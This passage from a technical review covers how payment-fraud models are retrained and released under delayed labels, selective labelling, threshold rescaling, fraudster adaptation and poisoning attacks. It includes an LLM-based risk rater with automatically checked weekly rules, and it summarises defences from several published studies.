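| TabSRA | Monthly refit on three months | 18.9% |
| TabSRA | Monthly incremental update | 18.3% |

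The adaptive random forest was the best of the models that learned from each record, but it performed worse than XGBoost in all eight months, even when XGBoost was never updated. This suggests that the gap came more from a weaker type of model than from a bad update schedule. Label order may also have contributed, because the forest received each month's frauds before most of the genuine accounts.

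TabSRA gives a cleaner comparison because the same network was both refitted and updated incrementally. The incremental updates came within 0.6 percentage points of refits on three months of data. This agrees with the Worldline results, although TabSRA was tested on a different kind of fraud and with a longer delay.

The amount of training data mattered as much as its age. An XGBoost model trained once on three months of data did slightly better than one refitted every month on a single month, because one month's 500 frauds are too few to learn from. Refitting on three months raised AUPRC by 22% over refitting on one month. A company that shortens its training window to keep up with drift can therefore get a worse model. Amekoe and colleagues note that banks are legally required to keep transaction records for several months, which weakens the privacy argument for incremental learning.

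One of the simpler models, a single decision tree that learns from each record, had an average AUPRC of 8.8%. Adding ADWIN reduced this to 2.0%. The researchers suspect that the drift test responded mainly to errors on genuine accounts and removed branches that recognised rare kinds of fraud.

They also ran the models on five artificial streams of a million cases each, with average delays of up to 70,000 cases. Longer delays slowed recovery from drift for both approaches, and the best batch model generally matched or beat the best record-by-record model at every delay. Unlike the delays in the bank's data, though, these delays did not depend on the outcome.

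### Replays from 2025 and 2026

In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) replayed nine weeks of payments from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, with labels arriving two weekly cycles late. The sample of 16,140 payments included all 813 confirmed frauds but only some of the genuine payments. They tested CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, both with and without periodic refitting.

They also tested a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rated each payment's risk from 1 to 5 after comparing it with the user's recent payments. The language model never changed, but each week a second AI agent proposed rules based on past errors, and a program added only those that passed a test on labelled payments. The rules could block a payment rated 3 or release one rated 4, but could not change more confident decisions. The table shows the change in recall, in percentage points, compared with CatBoost without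 refitting.

| System | All frauds | Sudden burst (206 frauds) | High-value frauds (55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, periodically refitted | +4.1 | +9.2 | −3.7 |
| Language model without rules | +5.0 | +38.4 | −16.4 |
| Language model with weekly rules | +12.3 | +41.7 | +10.9 |

Refitting helped overall, as it had on the older card data. It also raised recall on the burst of fraud in the eighth week, but the refitted model still missed many of those frauds. The labels for the burst became available only after the replay had ended, so no update schedule could have trained the model on the new pattern in time. The language model detected the burst from users' recent behaviour without labelled examples of it.

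The weekly rules resemble an incremental update, but people can read and remove them one at a time. They raised overall recall by 7.3 points while the share of blocked payments stayed at about 6%. CatBoost blocked only 5%, which accounts for some of its lower recall. The high-value results are uncertain because the 3.7-point loss from refitting is a difference of two frauds. Replacing the language model with newer releases made the results worse, so a company should replay a new release on its own payments before switching.

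Deprez, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems*, tested ways to reduce forgetting in models trained on transaction networks. One dataset was synthetic and contained eight laundering patterns, which the model learned one after another. With five rounds of training per pattern, plain incremental updating ended with an average F1 of 0.12 across the patterns, about what a model would score if it got one pattern entirely right and failed on the rest. After the model learned a pattern, its F1 on that pattern fell by an average of 0.65. Elastic weight consolidation reduced this fall only to 0.63, whereas gradient episodic memory (GEM) reduced it to 0.23. GEM stores some old examples and adjusts any update that would increase the model's errors on them.

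On real Bitcoin transactions, forgetting was slight with every method. With the data divided into seven periods and the same amount of training, plain updating lost 0.016 and GEM gained 0.011. Their average scores were 0.90 and 0.91, about what a model would score by labelling every transaction legal, since about 90% of the labelled transactions are legal. The synthetic test exaggerates forgetting because it withholds old patterns completely, while real launderers seldom abandon all their methods at once. Deprez and colleagues did not delay any labels.

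The newer work supports two older findings, that updating helps and that stored examples protect against forgetting. It does not repeat the comparison between daily refits and daily incremental updates on card payments, so the evidence that the two methods perform about equally still comes mainly from one company's data.

Newer models may also need fewer labels. Han and colleagues first trained a model on 24.5 million unlabelled payment histories, then adapted it to a digital-wallet business using 76 labelled frauds. The adapted model outperformed one of the same design trained from scratch on all 732 labelled frauds. A company with such a model might be able to refit on a shorter and more recent period than the three months that worked best at the French bank, but the researchers did not test this.

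### How a model shapes its successor's training data

In these replays, almost every payment eventually gets a label. A company that blocks payments gets labels only for those its current model lets through, so its next model learns only from them. This selective labeling happens without anyone deliberately corrupting the labels.

Suppose an online shop receives 1,000 orders a month for delivery to hotels, and 300 of them are fraudulent. The model blocks the 900 riskiest, including 298 frauds. The remaining 100 contain two frauds, so a new model trained only on them would estimate the risk of a hotel delivery at 2% instead of 30%. It might then let most of the frauds through, and the shop would find out only when the chargebacks arrived. Counting every blocked order as a fraud is no better, because 902 of the 1,000 orders would then be labeled fraudulent, including 602 legitimate ones that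 the new model would learn to block.

Lenders face the same problem with refused applicants. If a lender accepts only the most reliable self-employed applicants, a new model trained on their loans may assign a low risk to self-employment. Some lenders use reject inference, which uses the records of similar borrowers who got loans to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. The estimate fails if the lender refused people for reasons that the data does not record. Tan and colleagues at Coinbase used a similar method for payments. They looked at the outcomes of payments rated 3, which the system had allowed, to decide which payments rated 4 the rules could safely release.

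In some markets, a company can observe what happens after it rejects a transaction. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency trading system that tracks the market after declining a trade. A company that blocks a card payment gets no comparable data about what would have happened if the payment had gone through.

Another possible correction is to reweight the available labels so that kinds of payment investigators rarely check count for more. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this on investigators' labels, and alert precision fell. The riskiest payments were the most likely to be checked, so they received the lowest weights, although they were the most useful for finding fraud. Reweighting worked when the researchers selected payments by amount instead. It cannot help with a kind of payment that nobody ever checks or lets through.

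The shop could solve this last problem by letting through a random 5% of the hotel orders it would otherwise block, or 45 a month, and counting each one 20 times in training. About 15 would be frauds, which gives an estimate of 300 frauds among the blocked orders, close to the true 298. If the average fraud costs €100, the shop loses about €1,500 a month, while 30 genuine customers receive orders that it would have refused. The estimate is rough, with a 95% range of about 170 to 430. Halving that range would take four times as many orders and cost €6,000 a month.

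*Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning in E-Commerce Payment Fraud* (2026) notes that a missed fraud harms sellers as well as the platform, while a false block harms a legitimate buyer. A company can limit the harm by excluding large payments from the random group, but it then learns nothing about the blocked payments that could cost it most.

Random checks avoid these losses but take up investigators' time. If investigators used five of their 100 daily checks on payments drawn at random from all 160,000, they would find about one fraud every 100 days and miss as many as three or four a day among the alerts they skipped. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore such requests. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), which deals with insurance claims, proposes a compromise that makes the chance of investigation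 proportional to the predicted probability of fraud. A claim with a 20% probability would be four times as likely to be investigated as one with 5%, but the insurer would still check some claims that its model scores as low-risk.

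## How companies monitor and release updated models

When researchers replay past data, they switch to a new model as soon as they have trained it. A company first has to check the model, fit it into a running payment system and decide whether to release it. Several payment companies have automated the training but treat the release as a separate decision.

### How often companies retrain

Adyen, a Dutch payment company, retrains and redeploys its models every week by default, and sooner if needed (Mora, 2024, *How Adyen does AI*). It runs several versions of a model at the same time, each handling a different share of payments, and replaces the main version only when it is confident that another performs better.

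When Stripe launched Radar 2.0, an earlier version of its fraud product, it promised nightly training, according to Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*. Models trained and evaluated nightly aren't necessarily released daily, but Stripe has also made releases faster. Between February and August 2022, criminals tested stolen cards by making millions of tiny payments through Stripe's merchants. In response, Stripe's engineers rebuilt the flow of data into Radar so that they could launch an upgraded model within an hour instead of a day or two, according to Stripe's *How Stripe responded to a wave of card testing attacks*.

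A model launched within an hour can learn to detect a new attack only if it has labeled examples of it. Card networks don't label card tests, so Stripe made its own labels. According to American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam*, Stripe's staff combined successful card tests with intelligence on new attacks, analyses of fraud patterns and manual reviews. Stripe therefore didn't have to wait for chargebacks, and avoiding that wait probably mattered at least as much as the faster launch.

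Faster training does more than help companies keep models fresh. In mid-2022, Stripe removed the boosted trees from a model that combined them with a neural network, which cut training time by more than 85%, to under two hours. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that engineers used the time saved to run more experiments and train on larger datasets. Training on ten times as many payments still improved the model.

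Between updates, hand-written rules handle some of the patterns that the models have not yet learned. Adyen's merchants can add such rules, and PayPal (2018) described the same use in a presentation. An analyst can write a rule after seeing a few cases, without waiting for enough labels to retrain a model.

Software at the Brazilian digital bank Nubank retrains models automatically, then opens a pull request (a proposed change to the company's code) that compares the new model with the current one. The new model replaces the current one only after a person accepts the request. Nubank's Felipe Almeida thinks full automation is probably not worth the risk, because a faulty model making real decisions is among the worst things that can happen to such a company.

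The online retailer JD.com uses a language model to investigate suspicious cases and explain its conclusions, as described in *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The company retrains the model when the share of analyses that experts accept over seven days falls by 5%. In the meantime, staff can correct the knowledge base that the model uses, and these corrections take effect without retraining. Over 90 days, the system twice recovered after fraudsters changed tactics. The retraining trigger works quickly because experts review cases every day, but it measures whether they agree with the model, and they could make the same mistakes.

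Practice at banks seems to vary more. According to *Experimentation, deployment and monitoring Machine Learning models* (2024), Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, monitors its data and predictions to decide when to retrain, and its platform requires formal change management and stored logs. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026) uses interviews to describe a large bank in Kenya with at least 25 models for different customer groups. Another lender, which the study calls Moonshot, updated its models less regularly. One of its staff said they relied more on basic assumptions about borrowers' psychology than on constant updates.

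### Monitoring a model that fails silently

Ordinary software often crashes or reports an error when something breaks, but a classifier that receives an empty or broken feature may keep producing wrong scores, which Almeida calls failing silently. Nubank therefore monitors every input field of its credit model, including transaction amounts, times and description text. It also tracks totals such as transactions per customer, according to *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025).

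These checks can find a broken feed within a day, but they can't replace labels. Nubank's label for this model is whether a customer is 65 days late on a payment six months after the model scored them. Stripe has some earlier evidence on payments. According to its *Optimizing payments at scale*, Stripe predicts disputes and separately predicts whether a card is stolen, whether the card network will issue an early fraud warning, and whether Stripe itself would judge the payment fraudulent. A company that monitors such predictions separately doesn't have to treat every undisputed payment as genuine.

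### Which part of a foundation model changes

Many of the newest systems have two parts that a company can update at different times. The first is a transaction foundation model, a large network trained on many mostly unlabelled payment histories. It summarises each history as a list of numbers called an embedding. The second is a smaller classifier that uses the embedding to predict fraud or default. One foundation model, PRAGMA, was trained on 24 billion banking events and is used for credit scoring, fraud detection and other tasks, according to *CADENCE* (2026).

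The update that takes the least compute is refitting a classifier on new fraud labels without changing the large model that supplies some of its inputs. *CARTA* (2026), a research system tested on public and synthetic card data, allows this by keeping its large model frozen and passing 16 numbers to whichever classifier needs them. Stripe's approach also allows it, since the company adds embeddings as inputs to its existing models, as its head of data and AI explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model* (2025).

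If two kinds of payment get the same embedding and only one becomes popular with fraudsters, refitting the classifier on that embedding cannot separate them. Retraining the large model that produces the embedding might, but it also changes what the numbers in the embedding mean, so every classifier that uses them has to be refitted and tested. One update to the large model can therefore require dozens of releases.

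Nubank trains the large network and the classifier in its credit model together, which raised AUC by 1.25% over its earlier boosted trees. Training the large network first and the classifier afterwards raised AUC by 0.97%. If the original AUC were 0.75, the gains would be about 0.009 and 0.007. Training them in sequence would then give up only about 0.002 of AUC, and it would allow the classifier to be refitted separately. The gain from joint training lasted through a six-month test after the training period, so there is little reason to retrain the large network every week.

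*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) describes a system at Ant International that runs most of its network on every payment, within a 250-millisecond limit for the whole decision. The part that analyses links between users is too slow for this, so Ant computes each user's embedding in advance and looks it up when needed. A new embedding can therefore change a user's score even if the model's weights haven't changed.

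Other companies had not fully deployed their models when they described them. *TREASURE* (2025) describes Visa's plans for its foundation model, which include evaluating it offline, running it alongside the existing system and a regulatory review. *From lab to live* (Mora, 2025) describes Adyen's foundation model as still "highly exploratory".

### A release from snapshot to rollback

Suppose a payment company starts work on a new fraud model on 1 December, and its labels arrive as slowly as those at Ant International. A careful release could go as follows:

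1. **Freeze the data.** Save the payments and labels known on 1 December, with each payment as it looked when the company scored it.
2. **Refit the model** on payments up to the end of July.
3. **Test it on August**, the latest month for which about 94% of fraud labels have arrived. Compare it with the current model on the same payments.
4. **Start a shadow run** on a week of live payments.
5. **Reset the threshold** using the shadow scores.
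6. **Start a canary release** with 5% of payments. Check the threshold again.
7. **Release it fully**, and keep the old model ready to run.
8. **Roll back** if a serious fault appears, and restore the old threshold too.

The first step is hard because financial records change after the event. For example, a payment can go from pending to approved to reversed. Nubank compares current records with historical snapshots, and found that early repayments of "buy now, pay later" purchases were changing the recorded times of earlier transactions. A model trained on the altered records would have learned from information that did not exist when Nubank made its decisions.

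For the test, Almeida recommends a period that neither model has trained on, excluding cases whose labels are still immature. He also suggests testing groups of customers separately, since the average can improve even if the model gets worse for one group, and scoring a few invented cases that any good model should get right. Keeping the test data separate means that the new model has not been trained on any fraud since July. The company could refit it with August included, but would then release a model it had never tested.

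Engineers can also change a model by accident when they prepare it for use. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), which describes a money-laundering detector, gives the example of exporting boosted trees to another file format. The original software added up the trees' outputs with 64-bit precision, while the exported version used 32-bit precision. Even when the scores differ only slightly on average, payments near the threshold may switch from allowed to flagged, so the paper recommends comparing decisions at the live threshold. The shadow run should use the exported version for the same reason.

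Nubank tests its real-time models in shadow mode, and Adyen has used "ghost" models in the same way, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. A shadow run can reveal missing features, slow responses and a sudden jump in alerts, but not how customers react to being blocked, which is one reason for the canary release.

A short canary is useful for catching broken software and wrong thresholds, but poor for choosing between two working models. If the company has 100,000 payments a day, the canary handles 5,000 of them. At a normal alert rate of 0.5%, it should produce about 25 alerts a day, give or take five, so staff will notice on the first day if the rate doubles. But those 5,000 payments contain only about ten frauds. If the new model raises recall from 60% to 67.5%, the improvement would be about 2.7 standard errors after 30 days and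 300 frauds, and the company would still have to wait for the labels. In the simulations by Sadeghian and colleagues, canaries used to choose between working models rejected many useful updates.

Operators can roll back some systems without retraining a model. *PersonaAgent* (2026) describes a payment monitor with a frozen detector and a memory of how cards and merchants normally behave. Operators refresh the memory in packages, and if a new package shifts the scores unexpectedly, they can halt its activation or restore the previous one. If the memory is unavailable, the system uses the frozen detector's score. At Stripe, the engineers who own a model also lead the response when it gets worse, according to the job advert *Machine Learning Engineer, Radar*.

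### When a better model doubles the alerts

A retrained model may use the same scale from 0 to 1 as the old one, but the same score can mean something different. In an example from Feedzai (2026), which sells fraud detection to financial institutions, a threshold of 0.90 flags 1% of payments under one model and 5% under the next.

Suppose the company flags every payment that scores at least 0.90. On one day, 200 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent. The current model flags 500 payments, 120 of them fraudulent. To save time, engineers trained the new model on only half of the genuine payments. It ranks payments better, but halving the genuine payments doubled the odds of fraud in its scores. A payment that would have scored 0.82 (odds of about 4.5 to 1) now scores 0.90 (9 to 1).

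| | Old model, threshold 0.90 | New model, threshold 0.90 | New model, threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Frauds among them | 120 | 150 | 135 |
| Precision | 24% | 15% | 27% |
| Recall | 60% | 75% | 67.5% |

At the old threshold, the better model doubles the number of alerts. If investigators can check only 500 and take them in order of arrival, they will find about 75 frauds, fewer than the 120 they found with the worse model. If the company blocks flagged payments instead, it will block 850 genuine ones a day, up from 380. Raising the threshold to 0.95 brings the number of alerts back to 500 and catches 15 more frauds than the worse model did.

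The company could also convert the new scores to the old scale. If F_old(s) and F_new(s) are the shares of shadow-run payments that score at or below s under each model, the converted score is

s′ = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

A company can rescale a new model's scores so that each existing rule flags about as many payments as before. For example, if 99.5% of payments score below 0.95 on the new model and 99.5% scored below 0.90 on the old one, a new score of 0.95 is converted to 0.90. Feedzai's software, MUSE, similarly maps each new model's scores to a stable reference distribution. Feedzai says this cuts deployment time from weeks to minutes because its clients no longer have to coordinate new thresholds.

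Sift, which also sells fraud scores, considered letting each customer choose a model version and reset its own thresholds before upgrading. According to Sift's *Models in Disguise*, the company rejected this alternative because it would be a terrible experience for customers.

Almeida prefers calibrated probabilities, which would correct the doubled odds directly. Calibrated scores also produce more alerts when there is a real rise in fraud risk. If a company instead continually remaps its scores to a fixed distribution, the number of alerts stays the same even during an attack, and a population stability index (PSI) calculated on the remapped scores stays near zero. A company that remaps its scores would do better to fix the conversion at release and monitor the raw scores for drift.

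### ChequeMark, a retraining plan not yet in use

*ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud detector designed at the Royal Bank of Canada for cheques that businesses deposit after hours. The bank makes the money available the next business day, but a domestic cheque can take five business days to clear and a foreign one thirty. The detector combines boosted trees, an isolation forest and a neural network that analyses links between accounts. The researchers built and tested the scoring service but have not deployed retraining, because it needs real deposits with confirmed fraud labels and they had only synthetic data.

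They propose the following process:

1. Raise an alert if the average AUPRC over 30 days falls more than 5% below its baseline, or if a KS test on an important feature gives a p-value below 0.01.
2. Ask the relevant stakeholders to approve retraining.
3. Retrain all three models on 12 months of labelled data and choose their settings again.
4. Test them on held-out data and recalculate how much each one contributes to the combined score.
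5. Record each version as shadow, production or retired, and store the version number with every score.

Both triggers, one based on the KS test and the other on AUPRC, look too sensitive. If the bank compared two samples as large as the synthetic dataset, which has 17,093 clients, a gap of about 1.8 percentage points between the cumulative distributions would trigger the KS alert. The dataset also has only 438 fraudulent clients over 12 months, or roughly 36 a month. With 36 frauds and a true recall of 90%, measured recall would have a standard error of about five percentage points, and AUPRC is unlikely to be much steadier. Stakeholders would probably have to reject many alerts, and the plan doesn't include a method for deciding which ones.

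The 12-month training window covers every season, including Christmas. But if frauds are spread evenly over the year, a fraud method that first appeared last month can account for at most about 8% of the training frauds. The researchers hope that combining models will help catch new methods in the meantime. In a test on a group with more new accounts, the combined detector caught 80 of 88 frauds, and the boosted trees alone caught 79. The researchers split clients at random instead of by date, which they acknowledge is less rigorous than testing on later frauds.

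### Successes without comparisons

Companies mostly publish their successes, and many are also selling the product. Stripe reports that it halved the number of card tests that got through in 2022 without blocking more genuine payments. Its engineers had sped up releases, but they had also built a new model and added dozens of limits on how many requests a sender could make. Those limits alone blocked nearly 40 million card tests, so it is impossible to tell from the result how much the faster updates contributed.

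The way companies report gains can also make them hard to interpret. The Stack repeats Stripe's figure that its foundation model improved detection of card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the detection rate rose from 59% to 97%, an increase of 38 percentage points. The gain is still large, but it came from a new kind of model and doesn't show how often to update it. Nubank could not run live comparisons of every version of its credit model, because the labels took too long to arrive.

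*Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) cites a survey by the software company Algorithmia in which most companies took between 8 and 90 days to deploy a single model, and 18% took longer. The survey covered many industries and is several years old, so it is a poor guide to payment companies in 2026. But a company that needs 90 days to deploy a model would gain little from training one every night.

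Han and colleagues at Ant International ran a rare controlled test on live payments. They randomly divided about 28.2 million payments among competing models, including a tree model that the company had refitted repeatedly. The models also differed in design, so the test could not isolate the effect of refitting. To measure that effect, a company would have to randomly divide payments between two copies of the same model and refit one copy more often.

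The closest thing to a test of release policy comes from cryptocurrency forecasting. In *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (2026), each newly trained model had to beat the current one on later data before replacing it. Over 48 weeks, this rule rejected 414 of 528 proposed replacements and still gave better forecasts than replacing the model on a fixed schedule. Its advantage over continuous maintenance was only about 0.0005 of log loss per prediction, so the main benefit was far fewer changes to manage. Fraud models get their labels much later than market forecasts do, so a fraud team could not apply this rule as quickly.

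## Fraudsters who adapt and attacks on the update process

A new fraud model changes the data it will later receive, because fraudsters whose payments start to fail have good reason to try something else. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a fraud system designed at Amazon on the assumption that fraudsters respond to the company's past decisions. Testing a new model on historical records leaves out fraudsters' response to it, so such tests probably overstate how long an improvement will last.

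### Fraud that moves to another type

British victims lost almost as much in 2025 as in 2021 to scams in which they made the bank transfer themselves, but the kinds of scam had changed. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade body, gives losses for eight types of scam, which add up as follows:

| Year | Money diverted to a criminal posing as someone else | Money sent to a dishonest seller, investment firm or partner | Total |
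|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £284m | £299m | £583m |
| 2023 | £198m | £262m | £460m |
| 2025 | £139m | £437m | £576m |

Before a transfer, a bank can check that the account name matches the intended payee and show the customer a warning. This may stop a payment to someone posing as the victim's solicitor, but it does little against a fake investment firm that the victim means to pay. UK Finance cites this difference when discussing the shift. Some of the losses counted in 2025 happened earlier, because victims can take years to realise that an investment was a scam.

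In Britain, the average loss per case of card fraud on remote purchases fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. Total losses barely changed, from £432 million to £424 million, but the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million. Banks now often ask for a one-time passcode, and criminals trick cardholders into revealing it. The consumer organisation Which? suggests that fraudsters may also be choosing smaller payments to avoid banks' defences. A model that had learned to associate fraud with large purchases would probably miss many of these cases.

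Figures for the European Economic Area (EEA) suggest a similar movement. According to the EBA and ECB, fraud by credit transfer rose by 24% in 2024, while card fraud rose by only 4%. Card fraud rates were about 17 times higher for payments to recipients outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication, than for domestic payments. EBA (2025) reports that new types of fraud often target payments exempt from strong authentication or involve manipulating customers into authenticating the payment. But payments abroad may be riskier for other reasons too, and the EBA and ECB advise caution about trends drawn from only three years of data.

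A change in fraud that looks like a response to a new control may have begun before the control took effect. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many scam victims, but not for transfers abroad. Losses on international transfers rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £49.9 million in 2024, when the rule applied for only three months, and then to £69.6 million in 2025. Fraud also shifts as ordinary customers change how they bank. Cases in mobile banking rose by 21% in 2025 as more people used it.

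Annual totals can't show whether fraudsters take a week or six months to respond to a new control. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) says that research on card fraud lacks proper assessments of adaptive fraudsters. There is a little evidence on the defender's speed from the retailer JD.com, where the share of the model's analyses that experts accepted rose for about seven days after one retraining. However, Lu and colleagues measured this share as a seven-day average, which would keep rising for a week even if the model had improved overnight. A company could learn more from its own records by counting fraud attempts of each kind, including blocked ones, before and after every release.

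### How missed frauds become training data

Evasion means getting a fraud past the current model. Poisoning means influencing the training data so that a later model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. A single fraudulent payment can do both. If it gets through and nobody disputes it in time, the company labels it genuine, and the next model may learn that such payments are normal. A broken data feed can also put errors in the training data, but an attacker can choose the errors and repeat them.

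Monitoring may miss both kinds of attack. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points out that fraudsters who imitate ordinary customers can leave the distribution of features unchanged, and that when labels are late, poisoned records may enter retraining before anyone notices them.

The most detailed test on banking data comes from Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*. They used 475,767 transfers made from an Italian bank between October 2014 and February 2015. About 1% were frauds, most of them synthetic. A simulated attacker controlled 30 customers' accounts for two months, while the bank retrained its detector every week or every two weeks. Staff reviewed only the transfers the detector flagged, and all others entered the training data as genuine. Once the detector caught one fraud against a customer, the attacker could take nothing more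 from that account.

The table shows how much the attacker stole, in thousands of euros, when detectors were retrained every two weeks. Each range covers several attack strategies. An attacker with limited knowledge knew at most the detector's features, its update schedule, and some of the victims' past transfers. The last column is for detectors that had also trained on artificial frauds.

| Detector | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge | Limited knowledge, artificial frauds added |
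|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42–105 | 265–347 | 0–30 |
| Random forest with anomaly detector | 47–63 | 213–328 | 18–61 |
| Boosted trees | 117–265 | 363–468 | 0–3 |
| Neural network | 218–310 | 461–555 | 22–164 |
| Support vector machine | 187–350 | 836–1,029 | 1–96 |
| Logistic regression | 188–388 | 362–871 | 29–124 |

The type of detector mattered far more than the update schedule. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference between retraining weekly and every two weeks, except when an attacker with full knowledge targeted the neural network. That attacker stole €729,000–914,000 under weekly retraining and €461,000–555,000 under the slower schedule. The researchers consider full knowledge hardly achievable in practice.

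The experiment doesn't show how much of the losses poisoning caused, because every detector was retrained, leaving no unchanged one for comparison. The losses grew from week to week, but the simulated attacker was programmed to take more over time. Many features also summarise a customer's recent transfers, so an undetected fraud can immediately make the next one look more normal, even if nobody retrains the model. This might be one reason the retraining schedule made so little difference.

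*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) argues that the number of daily transactions makes a live fraud model very hard to poison, and that evasion is the greater risk. The Italian results are compatible with this view. With limited knowledge, the attacker got only about 55–114 frauds into the records, or 0.01–0.02% of all transfers. These were enough to rob 30 customers but may have changed the model very little.

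### What faster updates gain and lose

Suppose a payment company's labels arrive after 30 days, and it retrains its model manually once a month, then spends ten days on testing and approval. A label waits 15 days on average for the next training run, so it takes about 55 days for a model trained on a new fraud method to enter service. Daily automatic updates would shorten this to about 31 days. If investigators could label the new frauds within two days, the delay would be 27 days with monthly retraining and about three days with daily updates.

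Either way, the company saves about 25 days but leaves that much less time for someone to find a wrong label. With delays like those at Ant International, the share of fraud labels received would rise from about two-thirds to more than four-fifths in those 25 days. Manual retraining benefits from the later labels only if staff compare them with the training data before approving the model, and a hurried reviewer may not.

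Fast refitting is useful again once the company has found the bad records, because the company can remove them and have a clean model the next day. A model that learns incrementally is harder to clean, because deleting a record doesn't undo the adjustments the model has already made. The company may have to roll back to a version from before the attack and repeat the later updates with corrected labels.

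The Italian experiment cannot settle which schedule is safer overall. It compared only two automatic schedules, a week apart, and neither included human approval.

### Training on artificial frauds

Training on the artificial frauds in the last column of the table was the most successful defence in that experiment. The researchers altered genuine transfers to resemble careful frauds, kept those that the detector missed, and added them to the training data labelled as fraud. Boosted trees trained on this data stopped almost all theft by attackers with limited knowledge. Average losses to attackers with full knowledge, who also knew about the defence, fell by 24–76%, depending on the detector.

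This defence increased false alarms by 13–83%. The detectors already flagged 4.4–9.4% of genuine transfers without it, so at a bank with 100,000 genuine transfers a day, it would add at least 580 false alarms daily. The artificial frauds worked mainly by catching the first attempt against a customer, and were less effective once an attacker had got through.

*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice and Muñoz-González, 2018) proposed a different defence, which filters out training records that look unusual compared with a small set of trusted ones. It brought no consistent benefit on the Italian transfers. When the attacker had limited knowledge, the change in average losses ranged from a 32% fall to a 46% rise, a spread the researchers attribute largely to the choice of victims. The frauds imitated the customers' normal behaviour,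 so there were few unusual records to filter out.

### A fixed test set and limits on change

A company that tests each update on a random part of its newest data may test it on poisoned records. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) found that accuracy looked reasonable on test images taken from the poisoned data but was much worse on clean ones. Although the experiment involved no transactions, it supports testing updates on a fixed set of carefully checked payments that is never used for training.

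Such a set has to be very clean if the company also uses it to filter new records. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests in which five defences that compare new data with trusted examples all failed, even though less than 1% of the trusted examples were poisoned. *SAGE* instead uses a small verified set that includes known poisoned examples, labelled as such. A bank could similarly keep confirmed frauds from past attacks in its test set. Otherwise, an update that fails only on frauds against 30 customers may pass, because the average hardly changes. The bank would also need to add new frauds regularly, or the test would favour models that are good at catching old ones.

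Limits on how much each update can change a model are mostly proposals. For example, a company could hold back any update that lowers the scores for one kind of payment by more than 2%. This would stop a sudden shift but not a slow one, since 30 daily cuts of 2% would lower the scores by 45%. The company would need a second limit on the total change since an older, approved version. Both limits would delay a legitimate response to a new kind of fraud. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) aims for mathematical guarantees on how well a continually updated model withstands an attacker who reacts to it, but it is general research on online learning and does not test payments.

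### Waiting for labels and checking them

A holding period keeps new records out of training until more disputes have arrived. With Ant International's dispute delays, extending the wait from 30 days to 90 would cut the share of missed frauds wrongly labelled genuine from about a third to 6%. Frauds that victims are slow to notice would need a longer wait, and many investment scams would still be labelled genuine after 90 days.

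Waiting also makes the model older, so it does as much harm as an equally long label delay. A company could reduce the harm by holding back only payments presumed genuine and training on confirmed frauds at once. It would then have to leave new products out of the training data at first, because their earliest labelled payments may all be frauds.

The Coinbase replay is the closest test on real payments. Tan and colleagues left the scoring model unchanged and drew new rules only from errors whose labels had matured, and a program checked each rule before adding it. Recall improved, so updates can still be useful with a delay and an automatic check. But nobody tried to poison the update process, so the replay doesn't show how well these precautions would resist an attack.

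The evidence for checking labels is less direct. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels cut recall from 88% to 47%. Few attackers could corrupt that large a share of labels in payment data. Among 100,000 payments with 200 frauds, flipping 5% of labels at random would mislabel 4,990 genuine payments as fraud, and 96% of all fraud labels would then be false. The experiment shows that labels matter, but it doesn't show what effect a few dozen wrong ones would have.

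Paladini and colleagues did not test a separate check on labels. Checking 100 random transfers a day for the two months would probably have found only about two to four of the 55–114 hidden frauds. It would be more productive to review a customer's earlier transfers whenever the detector catches a fraud against that customer. When the attacker had limited knowledge, the detector eventually caught fraud on 53–91% of the victims' accounts, so this review could have corrected many labels. Disputes need checking too, since a customer may dispute a genuine payment by mistake or to get a refund.

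### An unchanged model for comparison

A company can also keep an approved model unchanged and run it on the same payments as the updated one. If the updated model allows 300 payments a day that the old one flags, investigators could check 20 of them. Most may be ordinary purchases that the updated model is right to accept, but a cluster of frauds among them would be a reason to stop the next update. Minato and colleagues used simulations to test less adaptive models for detecting drift, but not for detecting poisoning.

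The old model must have been trained on clean data, and the customer histories it uses also need protection. If both models use a history that contains undetected frauds, they may both accept the next fraud. The company could calculate the old model's features from records that have passed the holding period. After several months, ordinary drift will cause the two models to disagree so often that investigators can no longer check a useful share of the disagreements, and the company will have to approve a newer comparison model.

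## What supervisors and the law ask of a changing model

Supervisors publish guidance on how banks and lenders should approve an updated model, and the European Union has passed legal requirements for credit scoring that will apply from December 2027. The older guidance assumes that people change a model occasionally, so it needs some interpretation when software refits the model every week.

### The American guidance of April 2026

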